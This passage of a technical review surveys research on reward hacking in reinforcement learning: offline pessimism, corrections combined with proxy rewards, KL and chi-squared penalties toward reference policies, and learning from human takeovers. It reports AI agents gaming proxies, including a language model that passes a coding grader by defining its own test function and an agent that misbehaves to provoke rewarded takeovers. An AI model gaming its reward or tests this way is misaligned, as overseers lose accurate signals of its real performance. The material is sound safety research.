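The way Li and colleagues tuned their algorithms makes the effect look stronger than it would be in practice. For each dataset and reward, they chose the degree of pessimism from up to four settings by comparing true scores, which a designer usually doesn't have. The choice can also be unreliable. PSPI, another algorithm covered by the proofs, scored 101.1 on one hopper dataset with random rewards during tuning, but only 58.8 when they repeated the training with ten new seeds.

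They also deleted the recorded falls from the hopper and walker data before training on wrong rewards, because an agent could otherwise have stayed within the data by falling. On hopper data from random policies, ATAC scored 22.6 with zero reward and 5.6 with the true reward. When they deleted the falls for the true reward as well, its score rose to 18.8, so most of the apparent advantage of the zero reward came from editing the data. On the medium walker data, the score of CQL, which lowers its estimates for unrecorded actions, fell from 81.4 with the true reward to 2.0 with zero reward. But it also fell to 2.1 with the true reward once the falls were deleted, so the drop is not good evidence that CQL is sensitive to wrong rewards.

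In 15 robot-arm tasks, the information about the goal came from how the recordings ended. When the arm inserted a peg, for example, the episode stopped and the program marked the final state as terminal, which the learner treats like staying there forever. Failed attempts ran out of time after 500 steps. With the negated reward, ATAC inserted the peg in 92 per cent of trials, compared with 58 per cent for cloning, even though that reward was higher for long failures. Li and colleagues note that the original version of these tasks, which has no such marking, generally gives no positive bias. The designer still had to specify success, but in the data instead of the reward. The effect also varied across tasks. In picking objects from a bin, cloning succeeded 72 per cent of the time and ATAC only 41 per cent, even with the true reward.

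A designer can use the same mechanism on purpose by removing unwanted behaviour from the data. Li and colleagues tried this on 16 simulated safety tasks, deleting every transition with a safety cost and training ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. One of these, ATAC, kept its total cost within the limit in about half of the tasks, roughly as often as the best specialised safety algorithm for each task. In the tasks that involved driving in circles, its costs were about three to six times the limit.

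*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) found similar robustness in an offline agent for controlling blood sugar. Performance fell significantly only when the researchers negated all of the patients' reward labels, so the data's protection may have depended on some labels remaining correct. The researchers suggest pessimism as a possible cause of the robustness.

These results also affect how to interpret offline benchmarks. Fujimoto and Gu evaluated TD3+BC on the same kinds of simulated robot, so some of its score may have little to do with the reward. Li and colleagues recommend also training each algorithm on wrong rewards to measure how much the data alone contribute. This measurement requires the true return, so benchmark builders can use it, but someone who has only a proxy reward cannot.

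The data's influence can also be harmful. If staying within the data conflicts with what the designer wants, even the correct reward won't produce the right behaviour. Li and colleagues warn that an offline agent can pick up social biases from its data and that relabelling the rewards won't easily remove them.

### Why the guarantee does not cover a BC term or an online learner

Li and colleagues' theorem applies to learning from a fixed dataset with algorithms they have shown to be pessimistic enough, including ATAC, PSPI and several methods that learn a model of the environment. They describe behaviour regularisation, a family which includes TD3+BC, as one form of pessimism, but they do not prove the result for TD3+BC.

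A BC term compares the agent's action with a recorded one in a single state and ignores where the action leads. Suppose a supervisor stops a car's recording whenever a crash is near. The actions just before each stop are in the data, so the BC term encourages the agent to copy them. A pessimistic algorithm gives them a low value because no recorded steps follow. This difference depends on the recording ending there. If the supervisor instead takes the wheel and the recording continues, the data also include the recovery, so the approach to the danger no longer leads out of the data.

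Online learning removes the other condition. An online agent tries actions that score well under the proxy and adds the results to its buffer, so its data soon include behaviour that was missing from the human data. Pessimism about missing data then does little to keep the agent close to the human. The proxy therefore has to be accurate for everything the agent might try, rather than only for policies that stay within the recordings, as in offline learning.

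The theorem also does not account for the difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data, and it assumes that the agent observes the full state. It does not cover an online learner that combines a wrong reward with human actions.

### Combining a wrong reward with imperfect corrections

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, tested this combination directly. Their algorithm, ICoPro, learns online from a proxy reward and from corrective actions that may themselves be mistaken. The labeller corrects recordings of the agent afterwards instead of taking control. ICoPro builds on Rainbow, an algorithm for tasks with a small set of possible actions, and repeats three phases:

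1. **Data collection.** The agent acts for a while, usually 5,000 steps in the Atari games. The labeller sees short segments of this behaviour, 25 steps long in Atari, and can correct one action in each.
2. **Finetuning.** The learner trains on all the corrections so far with a margin loss, which pushes the value of the labeller's action above the others. It stops once the agent would choose the labeller's action in 98 per cent of the corrected states.
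3. **Propagation.** The learner trains on the proxy reward and keeps applying the margin loss, so that it doesn't forget the corrections.

The loss in the propagation phase is

$$L = L_1 + L_n + \tfrac{1}{2}L_{\text{human}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L_{\text{pseudo}}.$$

$L_1$ is the standard error between the critic's value and its one-step target. $L_n$ is the same error with a target that sums several steps of proxy reward (20 in most of the games), which spreads value back to earlier states faster. $L_{\text{human}}$ is the margin loss on the corrections. $L_{\text{pseudo}}$ applies the same margin loss in uncorrected states, treating the action preferred by an earlier copy of the agent as correct.

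These pseudo-labels matter because corrections covered at most 1 per cent of transitions. In most Atari games, the learner received 2,000 or 8,000 corrections over two million steps. Pseudo-labels stabilise training and can spread the effect of earlier corrections, but they contain no new human judgement. They may also help to preserve bad behaviour in states that nobody corrected.

### Results with simulated labellers

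Most of the labellers were programs. In the Atari games, the proxy reward was the sign of each change in score, so a gain of 1,000 points counted the same as a gain of 50. Jiang and colleagues evaluated the agents by the actual score. The table shows four of the games. Cloning used the larger set of corrections.

| Game | Labeller | Proxy reward only | Cloning only | ICoPro, more corrections | ICoPro, fewer corrections |
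|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 66.05 | 1.99 | 21.39 | 61.52 | 61.40 |
| Seaquest | 1,072 | 707 | 758 | 1,275 | 1,167 |
| Alien | 2,909 | 1,320 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 1,737 |
| Hero | 26,866 | 19,414 | 14,289 | 23,344 | 17,863 |

In Boxing the combination did far better than either source alone and came close to the labeller, and in Seaquest it beat the labeller. In Alien it only matched cloning, so adding the proxy reward did not help. In Hero, with 8,000 corrections instead of 16,000, it scored 17,863, below the 19,414 that Rainbow reached with the proxy alone. That gap is smaller than the spread between ICoPro's runs, but there is no sign that the corrections helped.

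These games are a weak test of whether corrections can repair a wrong reward, because the proxy was already close to the true score. The labellers were copies of Rainbow trained on the same proxy for longer. In Boxing, the labeller trained for 10 million steps and the ICoPro agent for 500,000, so the proxy alone was enough to reach a score of 66.05 given 20 times as much experience. The Boxing result mainly shows that corrections from a better-trained agent speed up learning.

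The simulated labellers were also unusually good at choosing what to correct. In each segment, they used their own value estimates to pick the state where the agent's action lost the most value. A person watching a replay would have to judge this by eye.

A simulated motorway provided a better test. The labeller had learned from a reward that favoured high speed and lane changes and penalised low speed and crashes. The agents learned from this reward or from one of four others, some of which covered only crashes. Jiang and colleagues report that ICoPro came close to the labeller's driving with all five rewards, while Rainbow's results were unstable and often poor. Here the corrections did supply preferences that some of the rewards lacked. The learner received 1,500 corrections over 150,000 steps (1 per cent). Success still meant driving like the labeller, which crashed in 10 per cent of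 episodes.

ICoPro also tolerated some bad corrections. Its performance held up on the motorway and in two Atari games while fewer than a quarter of the corrections were random. In Pong, one labeller scored only about −15, but ICoPro trained with its corrections scored above +10. Each point in Pong changes the score by exactly 1, so the proxy was the true reward and made up for the poor labeller. With bad labellers, more corrections could make the agent worse.

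### How much each part of ICoPro contributes

Jiang and colleagues adapted several older methods to use the same sparse corrections. Their version of DQfD, which has neither the finetuning phase nor the pseudo-labels, did about as well as ICoPro on the motorway but scored only 41.7 in Boxing with the larger set of corrections. In Hero, removing just the finetuning phase lowered ICoPro's score from 23,344 to 8,398, far below the score from training on the proxy reward alone. The learner still had the proxy reward, the corrections and the pseudo-labels, so access to both sources of information is not enough, and the result also depends heavily on how the algorithm combines them.

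The adapted version of PVP, a method designed to learn from takeovers without a reward, did poorly. Adding the proxy reward raised its score from 7.8 to 13.4 in Boxing but lowered it from 1,686 to 920 in MsPacman. PVP sets the value of the human's action to 1 and that of the rejected action to −1. Jiang and colleagues blame these fixed targets, which do not adjust to the scale of the reward.

An adaptation of RLIF, Luo and colleagues' method for learning from the timing of interventions, learned nothing. It gave a reward of −1 for each corrected action and 0 otherwise, but the labeller corrected at most 0.8 per cent of transitions. Neither result is much evidence about the original methods, which are designed for a supervisor who steps in whenever the agent behaves badly.

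### Results with human labellers

In a small user study, people provided fewer than 500 corrections per task. On the motorway task, the proxy reward only penalised crashes, while people were instructed to make the car drive as fast as possible, overtake when it could and avoid crashing. ICoPro reached an average speed of 29.0 out of 30 and crashed in 22 per cent of episodes. Behaviour cloning on the same corrections reached 27.9 and crashed in 41 per cent.

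This is the clearest case of the two sources making up for each other's flaws. The agent learned to prefer speed from the corrections, and the proxy reward helped it avoid some of the crashes that fast driving causes. The car still crashed in more than one episode in five. Each evaluation used 50 episodes, so the crash rates could be off by several percentage points.

In Seaquest, where the player controls a submarine, people wanted the agent to rescue divers, which the proxy reward did not properly encourage. ICoPro rescued an average of 3.2 divers per episode, compared with 2.1 for cloning and 1.9 for the simulated labeller. The proxy reward may have helped indirectly, because an agent that surfaces without a diver loses a life and so has fewer chances to score.

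### Which errors can offset each other

Jiang and colleagues argue that combining the reward with a labeller's corrections works because the two are usually wrong in different situations. They don't say what assumptions about these errors would guarantee a benefit. Being wrong in different situations isn't enough in general, because when the reward and a correction disagree, the learner has no direct way to tell which is right.

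The size of the reward's error matters as well. Suppose a state has two actions, both common in the buffer, and the proxy gives the agent's action a value of $q_a$ and the labeller's action a lower value of $q_h$. If the learner minimises a squared error for each value plus a margin loss with weight $w$, the margin loss can lower the first value by at most $w/2$ and raise the second by at most $w/2$. The labeller's action wins only if

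$$q_a - q_h < w.$$

ICoPro gives human corrections a weight of $w = 0.5$, so a correction can overturn a difference of 0.4 but not one of 0.6. This is only a rough guide, because ICoPro's actual loss is more complicated. The finetuning phase can enforce the labeller's choice however large the difference, but the propagation phase that follows pulls the values back towards the proxy. Such corrections can therefore fix a mild error in the reward more easily than a severe one.

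## How far a penalty on leaving the reference policy limits reward hacking

Unlike ICoPro's sparse corrections, a penalty for departing from a reference policy can apply at every step. Developers of language models routinely use such penalties. The reference is a policy whose behaviour the designer already finds acceptable, often one cloned from human data. The penalty keeps the agent near behaviour for which the reward was roughly right, but it contains no information about what the reward leaves out. How well it restrains the agent depends on how it measures distance from the reference.

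### Proxies that are right about familiar behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy by imagining typical behaviour. In ordinary traffic, for example, average speed is high when commutes are short, so it seems a sensible reward for a self-driving car. But average speed also rises if the car stops on an on-ramp and blocks everyone behind it. Motorway traffic no longer has to slow down for merging cars, while the drivers stuck on the ramp never arrive. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation in ordinary traffic is no evidence that high average speed means short commutes when a car blocks the ramp.

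They call a proxy correlated if its correlation $\rho$ with the true reward is positive over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when training on such a proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy. This definition is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' because the proxy may be arbitrarily wrong about behaviour the reference policy never shows.

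From this they derive a lower bound on the true reward. Let $G$ be a policy's improvement over the reference in average discounted reward per step, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference. Then

$$G_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\left(d^{\pi}(s,a)-d^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\right)^2}{d^{\text{ref}}(s,a)},$$

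where $d^{\pi}$ and $d^{\text{ref}}$ are the two policies' occupancy measures. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is large when the agent often visits pairs that are rare under the reference. If $\rho = 0.8$, $G_{\text{proxy}} = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 1.44$, the true reward improves by at least 0.35 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain requires $\chi^2 = 4$, the bound is −0.25 and guarantees no improvement.

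The proof separates out the part of the proxy that is unrelated to the true reward. This part has variance $1-\rho^2$ under the reference policy, and a policy can exploit it only by changing how often it visits certain pairs. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gain from a change of a given size.

Based on the bound, a designer could maximise the proxy return minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference. The designer can measure $\sigma$ by running the reference, but measuring $\rho$ requires the true reward. A designer who knows only that $\rho$ is positive could avoid hacking by setting $\lambda = \sigma$. However, the same inequality implies that $G_{\text{proxy}}$ never exceeds $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so at that weight no policy scores higher than the reference and the agent has no incentive to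 depart from it.

The guarantee covers only policies that stay within the state-action pairs the reference policy visits. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct tasks in which some policy is better than the reference under both the proxy and the true reward, but the bound never rises above zero.

### Why the penalty should cover states as well as actions

The usual penalty compares the action distributions of the learned policy and the reference policy in each state, typically using KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement in true reward, whatever its weight.

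Their counterexample relies on small changes adding up. The agent starts in a state where each step earns a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of −1. It can move to a second state, where the signs are reversed, but can't come back. Two further states, in which the rewards agree, make the overall correlation positive. If the reference policy has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the first state at each step and the learner has a 2 per cent chance, the KL divergence between their actions is only 0.004 nats (natural-log units) per step. But the learner stays in the good state for half as long on average.

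In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, a policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the reference can look almost identical to it action by action, while the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy measures reflects this drift because it compares the blood sugar levels that result from the two policies.

For chatbots, the action and occupancy penalties are usually equal, because a model that receives one prompt and gives one answer doesn't affect which prompts it sees.

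### The one-in-a-million path

The choice between KL and chi-squared matters even when states play no role. Suppose the reference policy takes a certain path once in a million runs, the proxy wrongly gives that path a reward of 1,000, and the learner raises its probability to 1 per cent. Treating each run as a single choice, the costs are

$$\text{KL} = 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.000001} + 0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999999} \approx 0.08 \text{ nats},$$

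$$\chi^2 \approx \frac{(0.01-0.000001)^2}{0.000001} \approx 100.$$

The learner gains about 10 in proxy reward with almost no KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues' objective instead uses the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which is about 10 here. If the proxy is accurate for all other runs and the path's true reward is no higher than an average run's, their formula gives $\lambda = 1$, so the penalty cancels the gain. If the path's true reward is −1,000 and the rewards of other runs vary widely, $\lambda$ is close to 2 and the penalty is about 20.

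A designer could also raise the weight $w$ on the KL penalty. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the odds of the path by $e^{1000/w}$, which gives the following probabilities.

| KL weight $w$ | How often the learner takes the path |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.015% |
| 109 | 1% |
| 72 | 52% |
| 50 | 99.8% |

A penalty weight of 200 keeps the reward-hacking path rare, but it also limits useful learning. If one ordinary choice is worth 10 more than another, the learner raises the odds of picking the better one by only 5 per cent.

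### Results in five environments

Neither policy's occupancy measure is available as a formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate how the two differ. Their algorithm, ORPO, collects runs from the current policy and the reference policy and trains a classifier to tell them apart. It uses the classifier's output to estimate how much more often the current policy visits each state-action pair than the reference does. ORPO subtracts a penalty based on this estimate from the proxy reward and updates the policy with PPO, a common on-policy algorithm.

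Besides traffic control, they tested four tasks:

- **Pandemic control:** the agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits the political cost of some decisions.
- **Glucose monitoring:** the agent doses insulin, and the proxy gives priority to the cost of the insulin over the patient's health.
- **Language model:** a small reward model serves as the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward.
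- **Tomato watering:** a robot on a grid gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, with each penalty at its best weight. Higher is better, and traffic and glucose scores are in thousands. The occupancy columns give results for penalties on state-action pairs.

| Task | Reference | No penalty | Action KL | Action χ² | Occupancy KL | Occupancy χ² | Trained on true reward |
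|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as action | same as action | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

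Without a penalty, all five agents performed well below the reference policy. Action penalties prevented this, but in glucose monitoring and pandemic control they produced no real improvement on the reference. The small gain from action KL in the pandemic task is within the noise. In glucose monitoring, the chi-squared occupancy penalty achieved about 86 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task it achieved only 11 per cent, or 16 per cent when it compared only states. A penalty that keeps the agent close to a mediocre reference also rules out much better policies.

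Chi-squared was not always the better measure, as the best pandemic result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on states alone. For the language model, the two median scores were close, but KL was less reliable. When a separate model compared the answers with the reference policy's, the worst of five seeds with KL won only 12 per cent of comparisons, while all five seeds with chi-squared won between 52 and 54 per cent.

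These are the results with the best weights, which Laidlaw and colleagues picked using the true reward. In glucose monitoring, the chi-squared occupancy penalty beat the reference at three of the seven weights they tried. Expressing the weight as a multiple of $\sigma$ seems to help, since the best form of this penalty needed about 0.2$\sigma$ in all four tasks other than the language model, although the raw weights differed by a factor of up to 400. The theoretical guarantee covers a weight of 0.2$\sigma$ only if $\rho$ is at least 0.98, so these results may be due more to the tuning than to the guarantee. At $\lambda = \sigma$, where exact optimisation would not have fallen below the reference, the glucose agent did fall below it, scoring −113.3, probably because of approximations in training.

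All the learners were on-policy. Laidlaw and colleagues made three of the reference policies by cloning a mathematical model of drivers, an insulin controller, and a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies. The language model's reference had learned from example answers, and the tomato robot's was a policy trained on the true reward with 10 per cent random actions added. None of the reference policies came from a person demonstrating the task, so the results don't show how well the method works with human recordings, which have gaps and inconsistencies.

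### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take the same assumption further. They consider every reward that has correlation $\rho$ with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. For a given policy they can calculate this worst reward exactly. In the notation above, the guaranteed improvement is

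$$\rho\, G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G_{\text{proxy}}^2}.$$

Unlike the earlier bound, this one subtracts $G_{\text{proxy}}^2$ from the divergence, because the proxy reward cannot rise without some departure from the reference policy. In the example with $\rho = 0.8$ and $\chi^2 = 1.44$, the guarantee rises from 0.35 to 0.40, but with $\chi^2 = 4$ it is still negative.

In another version of the method, the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance to other cars. The designer can then use the worst-case weights to see which features the policy neglects. This could be more useful than the tighter bound, since it points to what is missing from the reward.

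Liu and colleagues report that their method achieves better worst-case returns than ORPO in five environments, and higher and steadier average returns over a wide range of correlations. The first result is unsurprising because the method trains for worst-case return. Like ORPO, it is a policy-gradient method that compares the current policy's visits with the reference's, and its theory doesn't require the reference to be human. It can't protect the agent in places the reference never visits, where the worst-case reward can be arbitrarily bad.

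### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

The one-in-a-million path is harmful because the proxy's error there is so large. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that whether a KL penalty works can depend on how quickly such errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence from the reference arbitrarily close to zero.

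The proof generalises the example. The learner picks a very high reward $t$ and raises the chance of exceeding it to $10/t$, which adds about 10 to its average reward. The table shows the resulting KL divergence from the reference policy for a heavy-tailed reward and a light-tailed one.

| Reward threshold $t$ | New chance of exceeding $t$ | KL cost if the old chance was $1/t^2$ | KL cost if the old chance was $e^{-t}$ |
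|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0013 | 10.0 |

With heavy-tailed rewards, the learner can make its divergence from the reference policy negligible by choosing more extreme rewards, whereas with light tails the divergence stays at about 10 nats. If the extreme rewards are errors, the heavy-tailed policy's true reward is no better than the reference's, because it behaves like the reference almost all the time. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

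Light-tailed errors can lead to the opposite result. Suppose the proxy is the sum of the true reward and an independent error, both are light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. Weakening the KL penalty then makes the expected true reward grow without limit. With a penalty of weight $w$, the best policy weights each outcome by $e^{\text{proxy}/w}$, which is $e^{\text{true}/w}$ times $e^{\text{error}/w}$, so favouring high errors doesn't interfere with favouring high true rewards. This argument depends on independence, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors seem to violate it. In the on-ramp example, the error and the true reward aren't independent, because the same behaviour inflates the proxy and ruins the commute.

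Applying the KL penalty to occupancy measures doesn't remove the weakness. A chi-squared penalty is less prone to it. In the table's heavy-tailed case, the chi-squared divergence stays at about 100 however high the threshold $t$ is. It would also shrink towards zero as $t$ rose if the chance of exceeding $t$ fell only as $1/t^{1.5}$, but the proxy's variance would then be infinite, which Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem rules out.

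To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for chatbots. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also searched for text with unusually high rewards. If a policy produced their highest-reward text 1 per cent of the time, it would diverge from the reference policy by about 13 nats, but its average reward would rise by only about 0.02, so the text was a poor target for hacking.

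This is reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues measured the reward rather than its error, which is the quantity that matters. They trained no policy in these tests, either on-policy or off-policy. Their reference policy for the more realistic sample was a chat model, not a clone of people performing a task. Their theorem for heavy tails shows only that bad policies exist, and they expect the result of real training to depend on the details of the process.

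Capping the reward is a simple protection. If the wrongly rewarded path could yield at most 100, the learner would have to take it in 10 per cent of runs to raise its average reward by 10, and the KL divergence would rise from 0.08 to about 1.06 nats. But a cap can distort the reward, as clipping the scores did in Private Eye.

### When the reference is only a prediction of a human

So far the reference policy has been trustworthy. But a cloned policy predicts what a human would do, and it can assign some probability to actions the human would never take. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a KL penalty can't correct this.

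Suppose a human driver never runs a red light, while the clone runs one with probability 0.1 per cent. The clone is a good imitation, since the KL divergence from the human to the clone is only 0.001 nats. A learner that copies the clone exactly incurs no penalty, but the divergence from the learner to the human is infinite because the learner sometimes runs a red light and the human never does. Small divergences from human to clone and from learner to clone therefore don't imply a small divergence from learner to human.

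The problem is worst in new situations. A careful predictor with no data on how a person behaves in a flood has to assign some probability to many different actions. Reinforcement learning can then make the highest-reward ones more likely.

Cohen and colleagues formalise this with an ideal predictor that assigns weight to every computable model of the human, with more weight on shorter programs. For each model, there is another that behaves identically until some new event occurs and then maximises the agent's reward. No data from before the event can distinguish the two. If the second program is $\Delta$ bits longer, the predictor gives it at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first. A learner can therefore switch to near-optimal reward seeking after the event with a total KL divergence of roughly $\Delta$ bits. If $\Delta$ is 20, the total is about 14 nats, however long the agent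 runs after the event. An allowance of 0.01 nats per step adds up to that within 1,400 steps.

More human data helps surprisingly little, because the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex extremely slowly as the data grows. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem concerns which policies a KL limit permits, so it applies to both on-policy and off-policy learners. It assumes an ideal predictor that no one can compute, so a cloned neural network may not have the same fault to the same degree. Cohen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning, which is normally on-policy for language models, while penalising KL divergence from Mixtral-8x7B. Mixtral had been trained to predict text, much of it written by people, rather than to imitate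 someone doing the task. It seldom gave simple behaviours a very low probability, and the trained agent exploited this. Cohen and colleagues describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic. The experiment supports most of their argument, but not the claim that policies with near-maximal reward are especially simple.

Cohen and colleagues propose using a reference policy that asks a human for help when it is uncertain what the human would do. They summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The learner then has much less leftover probability to exploit, because the human handles the unclear cases. The proposal has formal guarantees, but its ideal version is impossible to compute, and they did not test it. It would also require a human to be available whenever the agent meets something new.

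### What the penalty costs in learning

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how a KL penalty affects both hacking and learning. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to solve programming problems. The grading program had a loophole that let the model define its own test function and earn full marks if that function ran without an error. Training was on-policy, and the reference policy was the model before this training, not a clone of human programmers.

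One study compared ordinary training with two KL penalties. The standard penalty applied to the model's answers under the training prompt, which told it to act as a programmer. The study's own method, persona-preserving regularisation, applied the penalty only to answers under the default prompt. The study then tested each model under four prompts, one of which prohibited hacking.

| Training | Correct solutions, training prompt | Correct solutions, average of four prompts | Hacked solutions |
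|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 39.5% | 0% |
| No KL penalty | 45.4% | 44.0% | 42–55% |
| Standard KL penalty | 40.7% | 40.3% | 0% |
| Penalty under default prompt | 44.2% | 44.2% | 0–0.2% |

The standard penalty eliminated hacking but also most of the improvement in accuracy. The size of this loss is uncertain, because accuracy without a penalty varied by about six percentage points between runs under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues' own method kept the improvement, so the trade-off depends on where the penalty applies as well as on its weight. They suggest that their penalty made the model less likely to try the loophole, so reinforcement learning had fewer successful hacks to reinforce.

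Some recent language-model projects omit the KL penalty when fixed rules determine the reward, as Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They add that the penalty slows training and may not improve performance. They instead subtract the squared size of the policy gradient from the objective, which steers training away from narrow peaks in the proxy reward, where they argue hacks often occur. They report better results than with a KL penalty in several language-model tasks. Training was on-policy, and the KL penalty's reference was the initial language model.

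This method needs no reference policy, but it would not help with every wrong reward. Ackermann and colleagues say they haven't shown that it prevents convergence to flat regions where the proxy is wrong. In the earlier speed example, the proxy has a smooth peak at 30 m/s, where the gradient is zero. The extra term is therefore zero too, and the car still drives at 30 m/s.

### What carries over to an off-policy BC term

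Laidlaw and colleagues' inequality compares two policies regardless of how they were trained, so it also holds for an off-policy agent with a BC term. But a BC term doesn't control the chi-squared divergence in that inequality, and it is weaker than the KL penalties above in two respects.

The usual BC loss, $-\log\pi(a \mid s)$ on human actions, amounts to a KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the human to the learner. It penalises the learner for giving low probability to actions the human took, but hardly for adding actions the human didn't take. In the one-in-a-million example, taking the path in 1 per cent of runs adds only 0.01 nats to the loss. Taking it in half of all runs adds 0.69 nats, compared with 6.2 for the KL penalty, and raises the proxy reward by about 500. If the human never took the path, the KL penalty would be infinite, while the BC loss would stay almost the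 same. The squared distance in TD3+BC does not depend on how rare an action is.

A behaviour-cloning (BC) term also applies only in recorded states, whereas the on-policy penalties in these experiments apply in any state the current policy visits. The designer could train a clone and penalise divergence from its predictions in unrecorded states, but Cohen and colleagues expect those predictions to be the least reliable. A KL penalty towards a prior policy in takeover learning has the same problem if the prior is a clone. A pessimistic offline learner with a survival instinct instead tries to avoid unrecorded states.

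Replay may make reward hacking worse. An on-policy learner discards the data from a chance hack after one round of updates, but an off-policy learner can train on it many times, so its critic may learn to assign the hack a high value after a single discovery. If Zhao and colleagues' penalties worked mainly by keeping the agent from trying the loophole, they might protect an off-policy agent less well. None of these experiments tested this.

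An occupancy penalty would address the problem of unrecorded states, and human recordings could provide the reference policy's data for the comparison. The learner's data is harder to obtain because a replay buffer mixes the behaviour of many older policies, so a classifier trained on it would estimate where the agent used to go. The designer would have to collect new runs or correct for the age of the data. Laidlaw and colleagues worked only with online learners and left the use of offline algorithms against reward hacking to future research.

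## Turning human takeovers into values and penalties when there is no reward

For many tasks nobody has written a reward, and the only feedback comes from a supervisor who watches the agent and takes over when it behaves badly. HG-DAgger trains on the supervisor's corrective actions and discards the steps when the agent was in control. The methods below keep the whole run and turn the takeovers into numbers that an off-policy learner can use in place of a reward.

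A takeover signals the human's disapproval and provides a corrective action. It is also weak evidence that the human found the earlier, unchallenged actions tolerable, but this is often misleading because people react late and overlook things. The methods differ mainly in how heavily they rely on each of these three signals.

### Proxy Value Propagation

In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023) train the critic directly on the human's judgement. In their method, PVP, the human presses a button to take control. While the button is down, the agent keeps proposing actions $a_n$, but only the human's action $a_h$ reaches the car. PVP stores both actions in a human buffer and puts steps without a takeover in a separate agent buffer.

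The critic then learns from two losses. One labels the human's action +1 and the overridden action −1:

$$J_{\text{PV}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a_n,a_h)}\left[(Q(s,a_h)-1)^2 + (Q(s,a_n)+1)^2\right].$$

The other is the critic's standard loss, known as the temporal-difference loss, with the reward removed from the target:

$$J_{\text{TD}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')}\left[\left(Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q'(s',a')\right)^2\right].$$

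Since the target contains no reward, values in unlabelled states can only come from the labels, through this loss or the network's generalisation. The resulting "proxy values" don't estimate the return from any reward, but the actor still learns to choose the actions with the highest values, as in TD3. For tasks with a few discrete actions, PVP picks the highest-valued action directly.

Sometimes the human keeps control after the agent has started proposing the right action. The labels then pull the same value towards both 1 and −1, and it settles at 0 if no other loss acts on it. The critic therefore learns less from an overlong takeover, but it doesn't learn to reject a good action.

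Each training batch takes half its transitions from each buffer so that the agent's data doesn't swamp rare but important demonstrations. For example, pulling away from a standstill takes only a few steps of each episode, and agents trained without this balance sometimes forgot how to do it.

The seemingly simpler scheme of giving a reward of +1 for human actions and −1 for overridden ones can't use the −1 rewards. A temporal-difference update requires the state that followed the action, and the overridden action never happened. That leaves only the +1 rewards. When Peng and colleagues tried this, the agent learned to misbehave constantly, because every takeover earned it more reward.

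### RLIF

RLIF, the algorithm by Luo and colleagues, avoids the problem of the missing next state by penalising a different action. If the human takes over at time $t$, the action that the agent carried out at $t-1$ receives a reward of −1. Every other transition, including those under human control, receives 0. An ordinary off-policy algorithm then learns from all the data.

The highest reward available in RLIF is 0, so any action the human does not interrupt is treated as fully acceptable unless it leads to a takeover later. The human's corrections show the learner what happens after such actions, but they also receive 0, and the agent gains nothing by provoking a takeover.

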